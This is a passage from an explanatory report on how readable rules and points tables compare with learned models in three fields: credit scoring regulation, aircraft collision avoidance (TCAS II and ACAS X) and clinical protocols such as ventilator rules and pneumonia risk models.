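The EU's AI Act instead regulates the scoring system itself. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring among high-risk uses, which carry duties such as documentation and human oversight. Fraud detection, for which lenders have used machine learning for years, is exempt. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the high-risk duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Private lenders' systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, which gives lenders a reason not to redesign old scorecards.

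All this applies only if the scorecard counts as AI. Banks lobbied to keep logistic regression out of the EU's definition of AI. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*, reported that the Commission had told national representatives it considered the technique AI. Two months later the Commission published its guidelines on the definition, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that they excluded systems based on logistic regression.

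The wording is less clear than that. It refers to systems that speed up logistic regression and similar methods. The example is a program that allocates telecommunications bandwidth, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that regression is still covered when it helps make decisions about people. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, wants it left out and describes logistic regression as a "traditional rule-based" model. That description is only partly right, because the model's multipliers are calculated from data.

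The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems define a credit score as a quantified representation of a person's ability and willingness to pay, but they don't settle what counts as AI. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), financial firms still struggle to apply the definition of AI to their existing systems.

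Even if lenders won the argument, they would still have to explain their decisions, because the Consumer Credit Directive also gives consumers the right to an explanation found in the AI Act. Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU's AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* reports that the European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with existing financial law and found this to be the only pair of "substantively identical" obligations.

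### What American regulators call a model

American bank regulators also distinguish models from some rule-based software. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on how banks should test and monitor their models. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex method that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes and software" that have no such theories behind their design or use.

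A rule that refuses anyone who went bankrupt in the past year is therefore outside the guidance. A scorecard is harder to classify because adding up its points is deterministic arithmetic, but a statistical method produced the points. The safer reading is that a fitted scorecard is still a model. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), applies the condition about theories only to software, a reading that would exempt every deterministic rule-based process from the guidance. Orrick expects that banks may be able to remove simple rule-based systems from their model inventories.

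The guidance still covers boosted trees because it applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and fast-changing, but the agencies still expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls for them. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI and rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

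A bank that writes a plain rule may now have less to document than one that fits a model. The advantage is modest because the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies won't criticize a bank merely for not following it.

### What the scorecard gives up

In FICO's white paper, researchers compared all three methods on millions of credit files. They gave each method the same data and predictors and tested how well it predicted serious trouble with bank-card payments over the next 24 months.

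| | Scorecards (FICO Score 9) | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.905 |
| KS | 63.2 | 63.5 | 64.3 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random good payer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the trees would rank 905 correctly and the scorecards 901. KS is the largest gap at any cutoff, in percentage points, between the share of defaulters below it and the share of good payers below it.

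Even a KS difference of 1.1 points might matter to a large lender. If 5,000 of its 100,000 applicants would default, and the whole difference came from catching more of them, the trees would prevent 55 more bad loans than the scorecards. At a loss of $10,000 per loan, that would save $550,000. The scorecards also took about 800 hours of work to build, compared with 40 for the trees.

However, when the researchers simulated paying off card debt, the trees lowered the scores of 9.2% of records. The scorecards lowered none, because their builders had ruled this out. A lender would have trouble explaining to a customer why paying off her debt had lowered her score.

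FICO, which sells scorecards, restricted the scorecards in its comparison but not the trees. A second test helps separate the effect of the restrictions from that of the points table. It used people whose files were too thin for an ordinary score but contained some negative information. The trees had a KS of 20.8 and the scorecard 19.7, which rose to 20.6 when FICO removed the restrictions. Most of the lost accuracy had come from the restrictions people imposed, and very little from adding up points.

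Independent studies from the same period also put tree-based methods ahead. *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight datasets and found that several beat logistic regression, especially those that combine many models. *Deep learning for credit scoring* (Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues, 2021) found that boosted trees did best and that deep neural networks did no better than shallow ones, despite needing much more computation.

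Neural networks have since improved on this kind of data. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, the network beat tuned boosted trees within seconds. National credit files are far larger, but a small lender with a few thousand loans may now lose more accuracy by keeping a scorecard than the older benchmarks suggest.

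### Models that can move in only one direction

Lenders can prevent the fault with paid-off debt without going back to a scorecard. They can require a model's estimate to move in only one direction as a given variable rises. Statisticians call this a monotonic constraint, and common software for boosted trees has it built in.

Suppose a tree splits borrowers at 79% utilization, adding 0.3 to ln(odds) for those below and subtracting 0.1 for those above. Lower utilization gets the higher value, as required, so the program allows the split. It then uses the midpoint, 0.1, as a limit for later splits. They can refine the estimates on each side, but they can't move the low-utilization side below 0.1 or the high-utilization side above it. The program repeats the check at every split on utilization. As a result, no tree can add more for higher utilization, and neither can the sum of the trees.

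A constraint covers only the inputs its builders thought to constrain. Paying off a card may change utilization, total debt and the number of accounts with a balance, so the builder has to constrain all three to be sure the score won't fall. Some real patterns also change direction. FICO's illustrative scorecard gives 55 points for two bank cards, 60 for three and 50 for four or more, and a one-direction constraint would flatten that peak. A constrained model can still have thousands of trees, so the lender still needs a tool to find reasons for a refusal.

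### Turning a learned model into a scorecard

FICO uses a learned model to find the patterns, then rewrites them as scorecard points. Rahman, a scientist at the company, describes the method in *Combining machine learning and scorecards to assess credit risk*. FICO first trains an ensemble of trees on the loan data. It then builds a scorecard, choosing the bins' weights to reproduce the ensemble's scores as closely as possible rather than calculating each bin's weight of evidence from counts of good and bad loans.

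This helps most when there are few loans to count. If a bin has 40 borrowers and one defaulted, the odds are 39 to 1. A second default would make them 19 to 1 and, on the scale above, lower the score of everyone in the bin by about 21 points before any multiplier. The ensemble gives each of the 40 an estimate that also draws on similar borrowers in other bins, so a single default has less influence. Experts can still restrict the finished card, and its reasons still come from subtraction.

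By 2018, FICO had used the method for a score in the United Kingdom. Rahman describes such hybrids as almost as predictive as the model they copy. That is a vendor's assessment, but it fits the thin-file test, in which an unrestricted scorecard came within 0.2 KS points of the trees. The hybrids also inherit the ensemble's weakness on kinds of applicants missing from its data. Lenders know how loans turned out only for people they accepted. When FICO extended four learned models to riskier applicants, the models agreed only where they had data.

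### Is the trade necessary?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders often give up little or no accuracy by using a readable model. When data consists of meaningful, well-prepared variables, as credit files do, many different models tend to be about equally accurate, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. She also argues that an explanation attached to an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary.

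FICO's results mostly support her on accuracy, although the gap on ordinary files was worth money. Lenders that use machine learning reply that such comparisons miss much of the benefit because they hold the data fixed. In 2019 the CFPB published results from Upstart, an online lender that combines machine learning with information such as education and employment. Its model approved 27% more applicants than a hypothetical traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. But the traditional model lacked both the extra data and the machine learning, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. A scorecard can use new data too. FICO's chief executive, Will Lansing, told American Banker that he saw no need to change the mathematics of the score and that the frontier was new data.

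These lenders also object to FICO presenting itself as the transparent option. In American Banker's *Fintechs slam the FICO score. The company's CEO says it's evolving*, Teddy Flo, chief legal officer of the lending-software company Zest AI, called FICO "the biggest black box out there". He said FICO itself uses a form of machine learning and won't disclose which features are in its model. Lansing replied that the score is "100% explained" and that FICO can state the variables, the weights and the reasons for a decision.

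FICO's scorecards are more transparent to its engineers than to applicants. The engineers can read every number on a card and trace any refusal to particular points, which is the control the points table was designed to give. An applicant receives up to four or five key factors but cannot recalculate her score. The card printed in FICO's white paper is marked as being for illustrative use only.

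## Flight software and collision avoidance

Aircraft makers have to show that software is safe before anyone flies with it, and the usual way of doing this assumes that people designed every part. The system that keeps airliners from colliding has followed this approach for more than thirty years. It runs on hand-written rules, but its engineers found them harder and harder to change, and the replacement is a table that a computer calculated.

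### How flight software gets approved

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. Engineers assess what would happen if a function failed. The worst plausible result sets the software's level, which determines how thoroughly they must test it.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
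|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every condition, with proof that each one matters by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a sharp rise in the crew's workload | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | Nothing under this standard |

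At the stricter levels, every line of code must trace to a requirement. Engineers break a broad requirement, such as "warn the crew of nearby traffic", into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for each. A reviewer can then trace between any requirement and the code that meets it, in either direction.

Suppose a program issues an alert only if another aircraft is close in distance, is close in altitude, and is not on the ground. These three conditions have eight possible combinations of true and false. At level A, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough. All three conditions are true in one test, and a different condition is false in each of the other three. For ten conditions joined this way, testers need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

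Testers write these tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests ran. If a line never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there.

### Why a trained network does not fit

The code that runs a neural network is short. It repeatedly multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to each sum. Programmers can trace that code to a requirement to do the arithmetic, and a few tests will exercise all of it. But the network's behavior depends on its weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. If someone replaced the weights of a network that recognizes runways with those of one that recognizes cats, the same tests would still cover all the code, so coverage no longer indicates whether the testing was thorough.

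SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned standard for machine learning in aviation, identifies the same gap. Humans design conventional software for humans, but the detailed design that training produces can't be traced directly to what the system is supposed to do. The problem starts with the requirements, because nobody can break "recognize a runway" into a complete list of smaller requirements that covers fog, snow, glare and worn paint. Engineers use example images to fill in what they can't write down. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behavior can't be separated from the data and the learning process behind it.

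Approval also depends on someone taking responsibility. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a system, and that regulators rely on the designer to answer for it. The FAA wants developers to stop describing AI in human terms because treating a program as a copilot makes it less clear which person is responsible for what the program does.

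### How much testing can prove

If engineers can't explain a network, they might try to show that it works by testing it for long enough. Suppose a system has a chance p of failing in any given hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

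**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n**

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one failure per 333 hours. Regulators usually want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show that, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. The hours would also have to resemble real service, and a change to the software could invalidate the count.

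DO-178C avoids this problem by not assigning software a failure rate. Instead, it relies on the care with which people write and check the code. This argument is indirect and has its own gap, because the checks can show that the code meets its requirements but not that the requirements are right.

### The rules in TCAS II

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, entered service in 1990 as a last defense when air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization. TCAS II issues instructions to climb, descend or level off, known as resolution advisories. If both aircraft have the equipment, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

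The rules start from an estimate called tau, the distance between two aircraft divided by their closing speed. If two airliners fly head-on at 450 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by a quarter of a nautical mile every second. When they are eight nautical miles apart, tau is 32 seconds. This is below the high-altitude threshold of 35 seconds, so the pair meets the distance condition. If they also meet a similar condition for altitude, TCAS II selects a direction and then the gentlest maneuver that should keep them far enough apart.

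Tau has a weakness when aircraft are going to miss each other. Suppose two aircraft will pass one nautical mile apart at a relative speed of 216 knots. With three miles of relative travel left before the closest point, tau is about 56 seconds. With one mile left, it is 33 seconds. With a tenth of a mile left, tau rises to 168 seconds because the distance is hardly shrinking, although the two aircraft are almost as close as they will get. If one suddenly turned toward the other, an alert based on tau would come too late.

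The designers therefore added a rule that stops tau from rising when two aircraft are on course to pass close together. The rule makes late alerts less likely, but it causes unneeded ones when aircraft approach parallel runways, where controllers bring them close together on purpose. EUROCONTROL describes cases in which aircraft about 600 feet apart vertically and one nautical mile horizontally got resolution advisories, and some crews broke off their landings. The rule has been in every operational version of TCAS II.

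A more serious fault was in the rules for reversing an advisory. On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging over Überlingen in Germany. The Tupolev's crew received a TCAS advisory to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. A controller who didn't know about these advisories told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they did. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. The version of TCAS then in use, 7.0, could reverse advisories that had stopped working, but not if the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude.

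Version 7.1 added rules to detect this situation. They allow a reversal only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory, so that pilots have had time to respond, and at least four seconds remain before the aircraft are closest. Anyone can read and argue about these conditions. But the standard for version 7.1 came out only in 2008, and European rules made it mandatory in 2015. In the five years after the collision, observers recorded eight more cases of the same problem in European airspace.

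TCAS II is the main evidence that hand-written rules are not always easy to repair. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos et al., 2010), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report for the FAA, described the system as containing "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". Engineers who had recently tried to correct one part of the logic had found unexpected effects in other parts. Michael Castle, a systems engineer who worked on TCAS II's successor for the FAA, explained in *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) that by then few people still understood the system well enough to change it.

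Engineers kept only partial control over the TCAS II rules. They could still test the rules and identify the missing condition after a failure, but they could no longer predict what a change would do elsewhere. Several organizations had added rules over decades, and many of them depended on one another. The rules were only partly responsible for the delay, since international committees had to agree on each change and airlines had to install it. A shop with 20 refund rules can predict the effects of a change and doesn't need outside approval or installation.

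### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Kochenderfer and his colleagues proposed that engineers describe how aircraft and pilots behave and how bad each outcome is, then have a computer work out what to do, instead of writing the rules themselves. The FAA began funding this approach in 2009, and the result is ACAS X, a family of systems. The version for airliners is ACAS Xa.

Engineers first reduce an encounter to a few numbers. The 2014 design used five: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's rate of climb or descent, the time until they are close horizontally, and the advisory already in force. Engineers then model what may happen. If a pilot is told to climb, for example, the model includes the chance that she responds late and the chance that the other aircraft speeds up its descent.

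People then set the loss for each event. In Castle's example, a near midair collision counts as a loss of 1 and an alert as a loss of 0.01, so one near collision is as bad as 100 alerts. If alerts carried no loss, the safest system would sound all the time.

A method called dynamic programming combines the model and the costs. It works backward from the moment when the aircraft are closest:

**cost of an action = its immediate cost + the average cost of the situations it may lead to**

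The average gives more weight to likelier situations, and the calculation assumes that the system will make the best choice in each of them.

Suppose that ten seconds before two aircraft pass, the chance of a near collision is 3% if the system does nothing and 0.2% if it gives an alert. If the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert, the expected penalty is 0.03 for doing nothing and 0.012 (0.01 + 0.002) for alerting, so alerting is the better choice.

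The computer then evaluates a situation ten seconds earlier. The aircraft have a 30% chance of drifting into the dangerous situation and a 70% chance of drifting safely apart. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.012, or 0.0036. An immediate alert has a penalty of at least 0.01, so the system should wait. In 2014 Castle said that more than 80% of TCAS II's alerts occurred when the aircraft were safely apart by design. A system that accounts for its later chances to act can avoid many of these alerts.

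The computer repeats this calculation for every combination of the five numbers on a fine grid and stores the costs in a table. During a flight, ACAS X estimates the situation about once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it looks up the costs for several possible situations and weights them by probability. It then picks the action with the lowest total. In one of Castle's examples, giving no alert had a cost of 0.8 and an alert to level off had a cost of 0.1, so ACAS X gave the alert.

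Some hand-written rules remain. Near the ground, for example, the system suppresses resolution advisories below a set altitude, whatever the table contains.

Engineers now repair ACAS X by changing a cost or a part of the model and recalculating the table, rather than by editing the response to one situation. The recalculation took about five minutes, according to FAA slides. A program tries many combinations of costs, and analysts occasionally stop it to examine the resulting behavior and revise the goals. This resembles how designers shape Gran Turismo Sophy through its reward, and it has the same drawback, since a new cost can change responses throughout the table. Engineers no longer have to trace these effects by hand, but they must simulate the whole system again.

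### Whether ACAS X is machine learning

A computer calculated the ACAS X table from a model and a list of penalties that people had written down, and anyone who repeats the calculation with the same inputs should get the same table. The FAA's roadmap describes ACAS X as using risk models "developed through machine learning", and The Bulletin's *ACAS X Provides Next-Generation Collision Avoidance* (2023) uses the same term, which is misleading because nobody trained the table on examples of good and bad advisories.

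Engineers use radar recordings to estimate how aircraft move, but they can check those estimates one at a time before generating the table. Kochenderfer and his colleagues expected this to make the models easier to justify to safety experts than the old rules. People wrote the goals of ACAS X and the form of its model but not its individual responses, so the system is neither quite hand-authored nor learned in the usual sense.

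EUROCONTROL's guide describes the approved system as using a numeric lookup table, and the design document for the drone version, ACAS Xu, which GlobalSpec lists, also describes one. Even so, the approved system is often said to run on neural networks, and Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* calls it "artificial-intelligence-augmented". The confusion probably comes from research on compressing the tables, which can become very large. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them in far less memory. Such a network only approximates the table, so engineers would have to check it again.

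A table is easier to check than a network because it is a finite list. Computer scientists have worked out mathematically when each advisory is safe and compared the results with an ACAS X table. They proved parts of the table safe but also found situations where following the advisory could lead to a near collision, which they reported to the developers.

### What the new system gained

In simulations that Castle presented in 2014, with data from several kinds of sensors, the probability of a near midair collision was 40 to 60% of that with TCAS II, and there were 30 to 40% fewer resolution advisories.

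EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared a later version with TCAS II in simulated European encounters. The later version issued about 60% fewer advisories. Its safety benefit was 16 to 24% greater when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% greater when one pilot did not. The second figure matters because EUROCONTROL found in radar recordings that pilots were correctly following only 55% of first advisories eight seconds after they appeared.

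TCAS II still prevented more near collisions when both aircraft had equipment and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, although the difference was small compared with ACAS Xa's overall gain. It also gave advisories in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. EUROCONTROL found that the additional encounters without advisories involved aircraft converging very slowly and didn't reduce safety. But advisories are less predictable for pilots, and the report recommends teaching them that they may not get one in a very close encounter.

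The simulated encounters represented about 30 billion flight hours, ten times the number that the 3/n rule requires for a rate of one in a billion hours. They are not conclusive, because a computer generated them from a little over 12 million hours of radar data. By the same rule, a kind of encounter that never appeared in that data could still happen as often as once in four million hours. EUROCONTROL therefore recommended monitoring the system in service.

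European rules have allowed ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II since March 2025, FlightGlobal reported. A month later, EUROCONTROL still did not know when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, so the case for ACAS Xa there rested on simulations and flight tests.

In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the jet's TCAS worked as designed, but its altitude limits prevented it from giving a resolution advisory. Investigators concluded that ACAS Xa and a related version for helicopters could have significantly reduced the risk. The National Transportation Safety Board wants ACAS X installed on new aircraft and retrofitted to existing ones.

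The FAA agreed to update the standards, and perhaps the altitude limits, but The Air Current reported that the agency did not commit to requiring ACAS X. Even changing an altitude limit, which is a single number, has side effects. When Rorie and Sadler (2026) at NASA asked pilots about lower limits, all favored them, provided that the change didn't cause many more unneeded alerts near the ground.

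### Runtime monitors

Aircraft makers can also use the Simplex arrangement, in which a simple, proven monitor guards a complex component. ASTM International standardized the idea as F3269, first for drones and later for aircraft in general. Developers put the complex function inside a boundary and build a monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function around it.

The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 meters per second and can slow its descent by 40 meters per second every second. It needs 100² ÷ (2 × 40), or 125 meters, to level off. At twice the rate of descent it needs 500 meters. A fixed minimum altitude would therefore either be too low for a steep dive or interfere with ordinary low flying.

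The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment because pilots would not accept a system that kept interrupting them. In 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had blacked out in a hard turn.

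In this case the complex controller is a human pilot, and nobody has to prove in advance how the pilot will fly. The same monitor could guard a neural network, and developers of self-driving cars use similar checks on planned routes. But a monitor that prevents crashes into the ground doesn't protect against other errors, such as a network mistaking a taxiway for a runway, when the descent may look normal. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assessed runtime monitoring among other safeguards and concluded that certification still needs significant advances before learned software can go into safety-critical systems.

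### Where approval of learned software stands

SAE International and EUROCAE are developing a standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, to fill the gap that DO-178C leaves. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

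The draft covers only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers can use it up to level C, so it excludes any function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee set these limits because the technology is new. The 3/n rule suggests another reason for the level C limit. Regulators usually want major failures, the kind that level C covers, to happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours. To show that, testers would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, which a manufacturer could plausibly collect. A second edition is supposed to add reinforcement learning.

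EASA is working on binding rules as well as guidance. On November 10, 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations in which the human is remote or absent, with comments closing on August 12 (EASA, 2026).

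The FAA's roadmap distinguishes between "learned" and "learning" AI. A learned system is fixed after training, so engineers can test the version that will fly. A learning system keeps changing in service, so earlier test results may not apply to it. The FAA plans separate methods for the two and wants to begin with low-risk uses. The first European approvals may follow the same pattern. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois says the first are most likely to be for systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

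Learned models can also help engineers build flight software without running on the aircraft. EASA holds that an AI tool may not need its own approval if people or other tools fully and independently verify its output. Similarly, Kochenderfer and his colleagues wrote in 2010 that certification would hardly have to change if engineers used the computer's calculations only as an aid in revising the TCAS rules.

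## Clinical protocols and risk scores

Hospitals use written rules and points tables for many decisions that a learned model could also make, such as how much air a ventilator should deliver or which patient a doctor should see next. A wrong decision can kill someone, as it can in aviation. Another difficulty, particular to hospitals, is that the records they would use to train a model only show how patients fared under the care their doctors chose.

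### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. With such predictions, doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and spares them hospital-acquired infections. Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared the methods in a 1997 paper, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains what the project did with the results.

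On one dataset, the best neural networks ranked patients by risk much better than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77, though the gap was only about 0.02 on another dataset. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

Researchers trying to predict which pneumonia patients needed hospital care tested several methods, including a program that learned readable rules. They were alarmed by one of its rules, which said that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a doctor who relied on the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home, where their risk would have been much higher than average.

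Anyone reading the list of rules could delete the one about asthma. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and the researchers could correct it by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive. The networks had almost certainly learned it too. The researchers could fix that, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they had no good way to find similar errors. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a network might have learned, without anyone noticing, that pregnancy lowers risk.

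Their caution was justified. When Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on one of the old datasets, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. No one on the 1990s project had noticed either problem. In AAAS's talk summary, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the original neural network had learned such patterns.

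### Models that a doctor can edit

The readable model was a generalized additive model. Like a scorecard, it adds up a contribution from each fact about the patient, but a program fits each contribution as a curve, so nobody has to choose bins:

**ln(odds of death) = base + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + … + terms for a few pairs of facts**

A doctor can view each f as a graph. The base is about −2.2, which corresponds to the average risk of roughly 10%. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If everything else about a patient contributes nothing, these two facts bring the total to −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. If the patient also has asthma and the asthma term subtracts 0.5 (an invented figure), the estimated risk falls to 21%. A doctor can set the asthma term to zero and get 30% again, with almost no effect on patients who don't have asthma.

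On a dataset of 14,199 patients, this model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the editable model closed most of that gap. Caruana and colleagues report no result for the dataset where the gap was 0.09, so it isn't clear how much of that gap an editable model could have closed. Much of the improvement came from the curves. For the original study, medical experts had divided age into ten ranges and had grouped other measurements similarly. When the researchers gave the editable model these ranges instead of exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

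A readable model can still be too large to review in full. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days, the model had more than 4,000 terms. Doctors could see which terms mattered most for one patient, but they could not realistically review every graph before using the model.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a session in which researchers and a physician edited the pneumonia model with a graphical tool. They removed the effect of asthma and smoothed out a sudden rise in risk between the ages of 81 and 87. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests correcting the asthma effect by adding the missing variable that explains it and retraining the model, after which asthma would probably raise the predicted risk. Removing the effect is quicker but still understates the danger of asthma.

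These repairs can lower a model's test scores. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model is marked correct for predicting that asthmatic patients do well, because those in the test data also received intensive care. He considers the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under present care. Doctors who plan to change that care need the edited version. Some of the accuracy a hospital loses by editing the model was therefore never useful for its purpose.

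### Rules for running a ventilator

Unlike a risk score, which leaves the decision to the doctor, a protocol specifies what to do. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), fluid fills the lungs and many patients need a ventilator. Large breaths can overstretch and injure the lungs, but small ones may not remove enough carbon dioxide. ARDSNet's *Mechanical Ventilation Protocol Summary* (2008), from a network of American research hospitals, sets out how to balance these risks.

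Staff first calculate a predicted body weight from height, because lung size depends more on height than on actual weight. For a woman who is 64 inches tall, the predicted weight is 45.5 + 2.3 × (64 − 60), or 54.7 kilograms. The ventilator starts with breaths of 8 milliliters per kilogram, or 438 milliliters. Staff reduce this by 1 milliliter per kilogram at least every two hours until it reaches 6 milliliters per kilogram, or 328 milliliters.

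At least every four hours, staff pause the ventilator for half a second after a breath in and measure the pressure. If it is above 30 centimeters of water, they make the breaths smaller, down to a minimum of 4 milliliters per kilogram. Smaller breaths let carbon dioxide build up, which makes the blood more acidic. If the blood's pH falls below 7.30, staff raise the breathing rate, up to 35 breaths a minute. If the pH is still below 7.15 at that rate, they may enlarge the breaths again, even if the pressure goes over 30. The protocol thus specifies in advance that correcting severe acidity takes priority over limiting pressure when the two goals conflict.

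The 6-milliliter rule comes from a randomized trial, *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000). Doctors started one group of patients at 6 milliliters per kilogram and the other at 12, then within the usual range. The researchers stopped the trial after enrolling 861 patients because 31.0% had died in the first group and 39.8% in the second. The trial shows that smaller breaths are better, but not that written rules are better than a doctor's judgment or a learned model, since it set the starting volume for both groups.

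Alan Morris, an intensive-care physician in Utah, has long argued for protocols detailed enough to make different clinicians act alike. Morris, Stagg and colleagues (2021) argue in *Enabling a learning healthcare system with automated computer protocols* that most decision-support tools leave gaps, which clinicians fill with their own interpretations. They want any two clinicians with the same information about a patient to make the same decision. Patients would still get different treatment, because the rules depend on each patient's measurements.

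By this standard, even the ARDSNet card is incomplete. It allows staff to choose any ventilator mode, and before testing whether a patient can breathe alone, they have to judge whether the patient's efforts are "acceptable". A computer protocol would need a measurable definition of "acceptable".

Computer protocols don't necessarily help patients recover faster. *Clinical study replicability and the pursuit of excellence* (Lanspa, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2015) discusses a 70-patient trial in which a commercial program and physiotherapists following a protocol took about the same time to get patients off the ventilator. The program's main advantage is that another hospital can repeat exactly what it did. It also can't skip a step. With written protocols, studies have repeatedly found low compliance, as *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation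 in children* (Jouvet, Hernert and Wysocki, 2011) notes.

### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, which learned a treatment policy from hospital records. It recommended doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and the possible doses into 25 combinations. They then used reinforcement learning to find the best combination for each state, with a reward when a patient survived and a penalty when one died.

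*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) presents the AI Clinician as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can produce useful treatment recommendations from intensive-care data. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that such systems could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

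But the researchers had not given the system's recommended doses to patients, so they had to estimate from old records what would have happened if doctors had followed its advice. One common method gives more weight to past patients whose doctors happened to do what the system recommends, and little or none to the rest.

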